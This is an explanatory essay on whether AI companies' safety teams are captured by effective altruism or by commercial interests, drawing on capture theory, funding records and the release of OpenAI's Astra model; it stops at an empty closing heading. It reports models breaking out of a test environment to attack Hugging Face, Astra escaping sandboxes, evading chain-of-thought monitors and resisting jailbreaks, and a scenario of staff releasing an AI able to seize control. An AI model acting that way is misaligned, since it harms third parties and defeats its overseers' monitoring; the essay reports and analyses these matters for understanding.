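# Are AI Companies' Safety Teams Captured by One Viewpoint? Internal Disputes and How They Shape Priorities

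## Safety teams, product staff and policy staff inside an AI company

Companies that build large AI models employ safety teams to find, measure or reduce harm from those models. The people on these teams help decide which dangers a company looks for and how hard it looks. Critics say that a single faction dominates the teams, but they disagree about which one. Some point to a movement preoccupied with human extinction, others to the companies' own commercial interests. The dispute matters more in late 2026 because the US government has begun to rely on such teams. On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House that by the end of the year each would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.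 The pledges are voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Two of the six companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, share an origin. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, without needing to earn a return. Large models were very expensive, so in 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit arm to take investors' money. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI staff, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic, which presented itself from the start as a company built around safety research. The two companies now compete for the same customers, OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude.

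### The kinds of safety team

Alignment researchers try to make a model do what its developers intend. Much of their work is on training methods. In the best known, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This is useful because judging an answer is often easier than writing one, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). That advantage shrinks once models do work that people cannot easily judge, so alignment researchers also study scalable oversight, which means finding ways for a weaker supervisor to check a stronger system. In one proposal, called debate, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, and a person judges whether the answer holds up. Other researchers work on interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, hoping to find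 problems that its behaviour would not reveal.

Dangerous-capability testers study what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own, such as help make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers. They run standard tests and also "red-team" the model, which means acting as a malicious user. Their results help determine the model's rating under the company's safety framework, its published rules linking measured dangers to required safeguards. The results also go into the system card, a report the company publishes with the model. OpenAI gave this job to its Preparedness team. In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI also made the team responsible for forecasting risks, running safety drills and reporting regularly to an advisory group drawn from across the company.

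Usage-policy and abuse-response staff deal mainly with models already in public use. They write the rules for customers, monitor how people use the models, act against violators, and pass what they learn back to upstream teams, as OpenAI (2025) described in an update for the Paris AI summit. Aleksander Madry, the first head of Preparedness, contrasted this work with his own team's in a talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*. He described safety as a spectrum, with the worry about "bad people exploiting our systems" at one end, and said a different group, Safety Systems, handled that worry.

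Responsible-AI or ethics groups check whether a system works worse for some people than for others, whether it leaks private information from its training data, and whether it produces hateful or misleading text. They review products before launch and write guidance for engineers. Their field also covers harms that tests of a finished model can't detect, such as the energy used to train it or the treatment of the workers who prepared its data.

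In practice, AI companies mix these jobs together. According to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI board member Zico Kolter listed the company's teams during the 2026 court battle between Musk and Altman. He named a safety systems team for guardrails and evaluations, the Preparedness team, an alignment team, a model policy team that writes the specification of how models should behave, and further teams for investigations. No group on the list had ethics or fairness in its name, although OpenAI does test its models for hateful output.

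OpenAI's reporting lines changed in July 2026, when it placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times then reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which OpenAI denied. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper and OpenAI agree that senior staff in existing teams now each take one subject, such as biological risk or cybersecurity. OpenAI added that its research leaders in these areas all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

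### Product staff and policy staff

Product staff build, launch and grow what the company sells, and their managers judge them by use and revenue. They have reason to want a safe model, since customers leave a product that deletes their files. But safeguards can also disrupt customers' work and use computing power. When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it warned that the new safety checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks that seemed unrelated to the danger being checked for. It also said that monitoring the model for unauthorised actions took significant computing power.

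Policy staff deal with governments and set the company's public position on laws. They succeed when the company gets rules it can accept and officials trust it. The usage-policy and model-policy teams, which write rules for customers and for models, count as safety teams. Safety staff have to carry out the promises that come out of talks with officials. In the December agreement with the White House, for example, the companies promised not only the internal team and the auditor but also a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December and minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

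### One model from training to release

OpenAI's Astra is a well-documented example of how a model is developed. Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from enormous datasets, and in reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Safety work starts before either stage ends, because a capable model can do damage while its makers are still testing it. In the summer of 2026, other OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI responded by pausing some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it isolated and monitored its systems more tightly.

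The next alarm concerned Astra itself. OpenAI's framework has two danger levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open routes without precedent, and the safeguards must then be in place during development too. For cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

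- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, with no human help;
- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it confirmed the rating, its first at that level, and on 3 September it released the model.

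OpenAI's announcements report outcomes and mention no disagreement among its staff over Astra, but the steps show where safety, product and policy staff can want different things.

Safety, product and policy staff can differ over what to test, and someone has to decide how much staff time and computing power each kind of danger gets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The testers worried that the model might have seen the answers in its training data, so they built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In further tests led by experts, it escaped the protective sandbox of a hardened web browser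 and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. Besides these cybersecurity results, the card has results on self-harm, violence, and, for users under 18, eating disorders, sexual content and emotional reliance.

Timing also causes friction. The release came less than four weeks after the August announcement, and OpenAI kept amending the system card afterwards. On 9 September it expanded on the limits of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests that it had run with the wrong configuration. A longer test period gives staff more chance to catch such problems but delays the release.

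Deciding what counts as a fail also takes judgement, because OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but sets no numerical threshold. In tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Whether 91.5% is enough depends on how much other defences catch, such as automatic filters and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts. However, Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed this on release day. The company added that the finding came largely from tests in which it had told the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions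 less often than Sol overall. OpenAI did not call the result a fail, though a reader who gives hidden reasoning a lot of weight could have.

At OpenAI, safety staff advise on releases, but executives who also answer for the company's revenue make the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards. The group can recommend release, further testing or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's announcement of that version. The company's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

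### Two research traditions

Researchers who work on harm from AI come largely from two traditions, which differ over the main danger. One is concerned with catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, up to extinction. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that machines much more intelligent than people could escape human control. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues turned this concern into an engineering agenda in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Its problems included reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted, and supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check.

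The other tradition focuses on harm that deployed systems already do, such as discrimination, fraud or damage to a user's mental health. It grew out of critical theory, the social study of science and applied ethics, and it emphasizes fairness, accountability and transparency. When a system fails, catastrophic-risk researchers tend to look for a badly specified goal, while ethics researchers tend to look for existing inequities that the system has absorbed and spread, and to ask whose interests the goal served.

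Ethics researchers say that attention to improbable future disasters draws money and talent away from helping people whom AI is harming now, many of them in marginalised groups. Catastrophic-risk researchers reply that calls for justice or inclusion are hard for engineers to implement. The term "AI safety" is also disputed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that people in the field often treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal to it or outside it. They would rather apply the term to all research aimed at reducing harm from AI, because a field's boundaries affect who works together and whom politicians consult as experts.

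The division shows up in co-authorship. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by their vocabulary. They found 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics, and 609 that mixed the two. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same category, and about 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two groups. But 51% of these authors had used the vocabulary of both fields somewhere in their work, so the separation is less complete than the co-authorship figures suggest. The study also excluded papers that had appeared only as preprints, which is how AI companies publish a good deal of their safety research.

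### Effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. It dates to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Part of the movement came to prioritize catastrophic risk from AI, reasoning that preventing extinction would do more good than almost anything else. Many adherents took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often in safety, and donors close to the movement have funded safety research and some of the companies. In a 2024 survey of the movement, about 69% of respondents were men, 75% were white and 70% leaned left politically, and their average age was 32.

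Many people outside EA also worry about extinction. In a 2026 Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Even so, several Trump administration officials attacked EA by name in September 2026, including Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, who called its ideology "dangerous". Michael is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the December deadlines with the six companies.

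## What "capture" means and what each version of the claim predicts

The idea of capture comes from the study of government regulators, some of which end up serving the industries they regulate. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss define capture as a process in which an industry deliberately acts to turn regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, and repeatedly succeeds. They thought people made the accusation too easily. An agency can side with an industry because it lacks staff, because politicians told it to, or because the industry is right. An accuser therefore has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it in the industry's favour, and show that the industry sought the change and plausibly caused it. They also allow for degrees of capture. When capture is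 weak, an agency does less good than it should, but the public is still better off with it than without it.

In the same volume, the legal scholar James Kwak describes cultural capture, in which officials can come to share an industry's outlook without bribes or job offers. They do so because they think of its people as their own kind (identity), look up to them (status) or move in the same circles (relationships). Kwak's main case was American financial regulation before the 2008 crisis, where the questions were hard and experts disagreed, so officials had more reason to rely on people they trusted. Cultural capture is difficult to prove because an official who has absorbed an industry's outlook behaves much like one who was persuaded by its arguments.

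Unlike a regulator, a safety team is employed by the company it has to restrain. Its purpose is to reduce harm from that company's models, and it is captured when its judgement consistently favours one group's interests or outlook over that purpose. The cause of ideological capture is a shared outlook, acting through hiring, funding and social ties, while commercial capture comes from the employer's interest in growth, acting through pay, promotion and control of information.

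The hardest part of applying Carpenter and Moss's test to safety teams is saying what an uncaptured team would have done. A critic who says that a team neglects discrimination needs a view of how much attention discrimination deserves compared with, say, engineered pandemics. People who put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% will disagree on this with people who put it near zero, however much they all know about the team.

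### Ideological capture and neglect of present-day harm

The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru made this charge as early as 2022, writing in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* that EA's ideology was "driving the research agenda" in AI and creating a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. Gebru extended the argument in 2024 with Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions). They traced much of the AI safety movement to a cluster of ideologies they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that the cluster took its idea of intelligence from eugenics and combines a promise of utopia with a threat of apocalypse.

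Where an idea came from is weak evidence of what a team does today. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, build on this history but also measure what researchers publish. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total to 6.4% and overtook ethics papers in the final year. Only 11% of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in the abstract, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Some researchers found that safety measures such as toxicity filters and alignment training harm speakers of African American English, but framed even this work as ethics. Silva and Oduro see the same boundary between safety and ethics in companies' safety frameworks, most of which have no trigger for discrimination.

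Part of the gap follows from Silva and Oduro's definitions. They defined safety research as work on highly capable systems and the dangers of misalignment, misuse and loss of control, and they put most research on social bias under ethics. They also didn't count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people, so a paper on keeping a model from helping to make a bioweapon could score zero. They acknowledge the problem with how they classified bias research and check their result with measures that don't depend on the categories. For example, of 254 papers focused on race, only 3 described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

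Another of their findings counts against the charge. Only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. About 72% were about interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training. Fear of extinction can motivate that work too, but so can wanting a product that follows instructions.

A more moderate version makes no claims about ancestry or motive. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. They object that extreme positions, both optimistic and pessimistic, drive too much of the debate and hinder effective governance. This objection could be right even if no faction has captured anyone.

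### Commercial capture

Other critics worry that people who fear catastrophe have become too dependent on the AI companies they want to restrain. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism's ties to AI companies leave it unable to stop them, and that the movement is too willing to let AI inherit the future. The essay appeared on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Shultz (2026) writes in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the listing left Anthropic with many newly rich employees who are effective altruists or at least curious about the movement.

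People who care about safety can join an AI company, become rich as it grows, and donate to organisations that study or criticise AI companies. Those organisations then have a reason to soften their criticism of the company that made their donors rich, even if nobody planned it. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, expects the listing to bring effective altruism (EA) billions of dollars and calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes the broader charge that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Safety researchers who own shares in their employer face more direct pressure, since a delayed release can cost them money.

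Control of information leaves fewer traces. In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains the decision at length. He spoke only for himself, but first shared the text with both organisations' communications staff. Even if such a review changes nothing, a researcher who expects one may write more cautiously from the start.

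Some commentators go further and say that the companies promote fear of extinction for profit. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists the motives they suggest: a product that could kill everyone sounds powerful, talk of extinction distracts from complaints about plagiarism and water use, and strict rules would keep out smaller rivals. Alexander replies that Dario Amodei was debating the danger with Eliezer Yudkowsky in October 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. According to openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger similarly told a Canadian parliamentary committee that these concerns go back decades, though he said chief executives may sometimes exaggerate them to promote a product.

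This is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear. It is weaker evidence against commercial capture, because pay can change what people conclude should be done about a danger without changing how serious they think it is. In 2017 Amodei spoke of an "arms race" between AI developers and hoped they could cooperate. Four years later he co-founded a competitor to OpenAI. He may honestly have judged that careful people do more good by running a leading AI company than by watching from outside, but the sequence of events fits that explanation and capture equally well.

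### Capture of companies and public policy

In September 2026, Trump administration officials accused the effective altruism (EA) movement of having too much power. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Nolan and Forlini report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude, said EA used "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, argued that groups tied to EA were part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher regulation ("doomer" is a mocking word for someone who expects AI to destroy humanity). In a memo, the White House accused the movement of preferring to save "shrimp over families", according to *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (AFP, via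 eNCA, 2026).

The officials had a stake in the matter. Nolan and Forlini describe an administration that feared losing ground to China and thought an AI slowdown could crash the stock market. Opponents of regulation could attack EA to discredit wider worry about AI before it led to laws. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had both issued loud warnings the week before, and Trump had quickly rejected an international slowdown.

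The blogger Venkatesh Rao makes a better argument for the claim. *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026) describes an "EA formation" that extends from philanthropy and the rationalist community into AI governance and parts of the AI companies. In this account, people belong to the formation because the same ideas and methods have shaped them, whether or not they are formal members of anything. They openly try to change careers, institutions and the use of money, so their influence requires no secret plan. Rao thinks they are good at stating uncertainty within a model, such as 60% confidence instead of 80%, but bad at doubting the model itself, including its assumptions about which futures matter and who may set priorities. A team with this habit could be honest and diligent and still miss harms that its methods don't count.

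Under so loose a definition, almost anyone who fears advanced AI might belong to the formation, so it is hard to say what evidence would clear a team of the charge. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, is more specific. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning that the companies were gambling with human lives. Goertzel portrays him as a long-time believer in AI doom who entered the industry with those views and then publicised his exit with a network's help. Even if that is right, an organised resignation shows skill with the media rather than control of a company, which would show up in the company's decisions.

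The officials' claim requires safety staff to sway executives and the company to sway the government. In public, the officials have mostly attacked the movement's beliefs and rhetoric and said little about how safety teams work. People worried about catastrophic risk founded Anthropic, so there was nothing for a safety team to take over. The accusation has also changed. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) complained that the network was securing policies that favoured Silicon Valley. Three years later, officials accused the network of trying to hold the industry back.

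### Utilitarian ethics as a danger

In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks objects to what some safety staff may ultimately want. He argues that many people who develop AI hold or lean towards total utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the greatest sum of wellbeing. The theory gives no preference to humans, so if AI systems became sentient, their pleasure would count as much as ours. They might also feel more of it per watt and exist in far greater numbers, in which case giving AI nearly everything would produce the greatest total. Hendrycks sees the same priorities even in a compromise described by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, which leaves humanity 0.01% of resources.

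This could be dangerous even if nobody wants extinction. Hendrycks imagines the public voting to limit AI's power and keep people in charge. Staff who thought AI would govern better, and who feared losing a vast amount of future wellbeing, might then release a system able to take control. He calls this an "insider threat" and suggests that the US government block utilitarian influence once AI companies depend less on human researchers.

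Hendrycks reconciles this with the complaint that EA is preoccupied with extinction by using a distinction that Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes made, between threats to intelligent life of any kind and threats to humans in particular. If happy AI systems replaced humanity, that would be a disaster only in the second sense.

The evidence that safety teams think this way is thin. Hendrycks cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI would be morally superior, but this is one person's figure for a whole industry. He also points to personal ties. Dario Amodei shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two central EA organisations, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's personality, was once married to William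 MacAskill. Kwak had this kind of relationship in mind, but such ties don't show what anyone would do with a dangerous model. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of these people would endorse extinction.

Utilitarians also have reasons to want humans in control. AI may never be sentient, or it may suffer, and a system that escaped its makers' control would pursue whatever goal it had, which might not be anyone's happiness. For now, a utilitarian and a worried parent can support the same alignment research. They would disagree mainly if the research succeeded and people had to decide how much power to give AI.

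### Selection, shared evidence and a divided movement

Safety staff may have chosen their jobs because they already feared the risks. Carlsmith began studying the dangers of advanced AI at Open Philanthropy in 2019, almost seven years before joining Anthropic. By Goertzel's own account, Coxon held his beliefs before he worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. Self-selection is a good reply to the claim that an employer's money created the belief, since the belief came first. It is a weaker reply to the claim of ideological capture, which can happen entirely through hiring. A team that recruits from one social circle can become narrow without any member changing their mind. It would help to know whether people with other worries apply, get hired and stay.

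A shared view may also come from shared evidence. Alexander points out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who won the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, began warning publicly about AI's dangers in 2023, and that many academics with no company affiliation are worried. If people with different employers reach the same conclusion, pay is unlikely to explain it. But the third winner, Yann LeCun, has the same evidence and isn't worried, though running an AI company may influence his view. People who agree about a danger can still disagree about priorities. Someone can accept a 10% chance of extinction and still want a company to act this year to fix a chatbot that is harming its users.

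The effective altruism (EA) movement is divided. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, describes people who think AI is more than 50% likely to kill everyone as a loud minority, and suspects that some privately believe the odds are lower but project certainty to spur action. Most people in AI safety whom Olvera knows work on concrete subjects such as computer chips, cybersecurity and nuclear risk, and many newcomers enter through the field's own training programmes rather than through EA. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* describes a split between people who expect EA to fade away and people who want it to return to global health and animal welfare. It instead proposes a wider programme on the transition to advanced AI that would include the welfare of AI systems. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health and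 development had for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI.

These divisions make a coordinated takeover of companies and governments less plausible. A particular team could still be captured, because a company could recruit from just one wing of the movement.

### Predictions and how to tell them apart

The table gives a strong form of each view, since a weak form could accommodate almost any evidence.

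| View | Hiring | Publications | Disputes | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ideology has captured the team | Recruits come from one circle; people with other worries rarely get in or stay | Many papers on catastrophic risk, few on harm to users | Staff fight over catastrophic risk and let present-day harm pass | Catastrophic risk gets staff and computing power even where present-day harm is cheap to fix |
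| The employer has captured the team | Many outlooks are welcome if recruits accept the pace of release | Findings that hurt sales appear late or never | Staff give way when a safeguard threatens revenue, or they leave | Money goes to safeguards that customers or officials demand |
| The team has captured the company and public policy | People with the team's outlook hold executive and policy posts | Company policy papers repeat the team's arguments | Safety staff usually beat product staff | The company gives up revenue and lobbies for strict rules |
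| The team's ethics are a danger | Leaders favour fellow utilitarians | More work on AI welfare and on giving AI authority | Staff resist human control when it would cost AI wellbeing | AI welfare gains at the expense of human control |
| No capture | Recruits share a concern but come from many backgrounds | Topics change as evidence changes | Alliances differ from case to case | Spending follows the likelihood and severity of harm |

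Ideological and commercial capture both predict that a team will neglect harm to users, the first because staff think the harm is unimportant and the second because fixing it might reduce use of the product. Evidence of neglect alone therefore can't distinguish between them. The most useful cases are those where the team's views and the company's financial interests would lead to different priorities.

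Suppose a safeguard against catastrophic risk would delay a profitable model. An ideologically captured team would insist on the safeguard, while a commercially captured team would find reasons to do without it. If the team insists and executives overrule it, the officials' claim that the company is captured is wrong, at least for that decision. For safeguards that please customers, such as a filter for hateful text, a commercially captured team would work on them readily, and an ideologically captured team would show little interest. An uncaptured team might do any of these things in a single case, but over many cases its choices should follow the size of the harm and the cost of preventing it, and change when new measurements arrive.

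Applying the test requires knowing what the safety staff recommended and why, as well as the outcome. OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming its first Critical rating, but the safeguards may have satisfied the safety staff, or the staff may have given way. An episode from 2017 is clearer because a participant described the argument. Page Hedley, an adviser Amodei had hired at OpenAI, proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid a dangerous race. Hedley recalled, in a passage Alexander quotes from The New Yorker, that Greg Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Alexander adds that Brockman usually won the conflicts between his business faction and Amodei's safety faction. That counts against the idea that safety staff controlled OpenAI in those years.

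Another measure is how much people give up to act against their employer's interests. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies called for tools to slow automated AI development, as Fortune (2026) reports. Their request ran against their employers' interest in speed, but with so many signers, each gave up little. Coxon gave up far more by leaving two months before his shares were due to vest. His resignation is strong evidence that money had not captured him, but it isn't evidence about the colleagues who stayed. If the people most willing to defy an employer keep leaving, the remaining team becomes easier for the company to capture.

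## Field studies and funding records: who safety researchers are and how they work

Part of the claim of ideological capture is that people learn to see AI's dangers in a certain way within one social circle, then bring that view to the companies that hire them. The information scholar Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied this circle in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism (EA), longtermism and human extinction have merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and methods of producing knowledge. They examined the community's web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

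### How a shared view spreads

Ahmed and colleagues describe how someone might join the AI safety community, using an imaginary computer science student at an American university who worries about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads books like *Superintelligence*, follows online forum debates about how AI will shape humanity's future and decides to work on the danger. After joining a company that builds language models, the student spends free time reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Nobody has to give this student orders, because one community has supplied the friends, the reading list, the career advice and much of the research literature.

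Forecasts and prizes can have a similar effect. A forecast expresses a worry as a number that journalists and officials can quote, and a prize pays newcomers to work on questions its sponsors chose. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker linked to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, gave large sums to this network. The fund dissolved after the exchange went bankrupt, but Ahmed and colleagues think many of its grants had already strengthened the community and its influence on outsiders.

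The study has no comparison group because Ahmed and colleagues wanted to describe the safety community in depth and left out other communities, including AI ethics. Ethics researchers also have their own conferences and journals, and without a comparison the study can't show whether safety researchers are unusually closed or behave like people in any young field. It also can't show how many members of a company's safety teams belong to the community, or whether belonging changes what they recommend. Forums and prize competitions are mostly outside the companies, away from managers and launch dates. According to a talk notice from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the group treated the working practices of alignment researchers as a separate project.

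Ahmed criticizes the community as well as observing it. In the UCLA DataX interview *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed objects that philanthropic money places journalism fellows in major newsrooms, and that some of them arrive with the safety community's assumptions. Ahmed adds that people from the AI safety field have recently made up about a fifth of TIME magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in AI, which readers could mistake for a consensus among experts. That fraction depends on whom Ahmed counts as part of the field, and it doesn't show whether those people gained their influence through money or good arguments.

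Members of the community can change their minds together. *From paperclips to bombs*, a text analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, tracked how writers in the community framed AI risk over time. Their attention moved strongly towards tangible risks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and somewhat further after GPT-4. Most of them wrote about the full range of risks, so the change didn't come from a split into rival camps. The community seems to have been responding to events more than repeating a fixed doctrine. But a tangible risk isn't necessarily a present-day harm. A writer can worry a great deal about the tangible danger of a chatbot explaining how to build a weapon, and give no thought to discrimination in hiring.

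Views can also spread by deference. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, is based on interviews with safety researchers between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to answer from their own picture of the world without deferring to others, which suggests that the interviewer saw deference as a real possibility. The interviewer also asked which research would do most to reduce existential risk, so the answers can't be used to estimate how many safety researchers put that risk first.

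Deference does more damage when nobody checks results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team test of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some depth. The sample was small and read by one person, and the true share of independently checked papers could be as high as 28%. Navaie also lists weak verification among the habits of mainstream AI research, so this is a poor reason to single out the safety community. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers worried about extinction lost some of academia's strengths as well as its drawbacks when they built their own intellectual community.

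*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with researchers at leading AI companies and universities about AI that could automate AI research. Everyone from the companies reported regular discussions at work about AI improving itself. Some said that "deep believers" often leave academia for the companies, which is self-selection. But one participant had noticed that even company staff who don't believe in artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) have these discussions, so the workplace may shape views as well.

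The participants disagreed about what causes the divide. Company researchers said they had watched the sceptics' arguments fail year after year. Academics described a culture made cautious by decades of unfulfilled promises and critical peer review. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies answer to investors, who reward big promises. All of these explanations could be true, and the interviews can't show how much each contributes. The interviews also concern the pace of progress, and someone who expects very rapid progress could still prioritise any of several dangers.

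Training in research methods could also explain the neglect of harm to users. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) compares how safety and ethics researchers regard interviews, surveys, behavioural experiments and other research on people. Technical researchers were more likely to undervalue these methods and collaborated across disciplines less often. The study attributes the differences largely to low familiarity with the methods and to incompatible ideas about what counts as knowledge. People who are good at testing models will tend to look for dangers that such tests can reveal, which may not include a user's slowly growing dependence on a chatbot over six months. A company could correct this by hiring different specialists, without changing anyone's beliefs about extinction.

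### Money and personal ties

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the philanthropic organisation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). AlgorithmWatch cites the figure as a sign of how far the fear of superintelligence steers resources. Its other examples are harder to attribute to one movement. OpenAI has offered grants since 2023 for research on aligning superhuman systems, and governments, companies, venture capitalists and philanthropists jointly fund Britain's Alignment Project. Alignment research also helps companies sell models, so a large budget for it could reflect ideological capture, commercial capture, both or neither.

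Grants to outside researchers can still affect company teams, since the recipients may later take jobs there. Ahmed and colleagues list career programmes among the main ways the community extends its reach, and they find its members in industry, universities and policy organisations. Joe Carlsmith's move from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic is an example at a senior level. Showing that such moves dominate recruitment would require career histories for a whole team, including members whose careers nobody has written about.

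Anthropic has close personal ties to EA, but its chief executive's own position is unclear. The AFP article on eNCA describes Dario Amodei as a key figure in the movement's early days. The photo caption says he now denies any link, but the article itself says only that he "distances himself". He once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who is now his brother-in-law. Those ties would be hard to reconcile with a flat denial, but they don't contradict him if he means only that he no longer identifies with the movement.

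The label may not matter much. EA has no leader or spokesperson, and Shanil Wijesinghe, a participant at its New York conference in October, told AFP that it was based on values, not identity. If so, Amodei could still hold EA's priorities after rejecting the name, or he could have dropped them while keeping old friends. His decisions about money and releases are better evidence of his priorities than his denial or his family.

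### The survey of effective altruists

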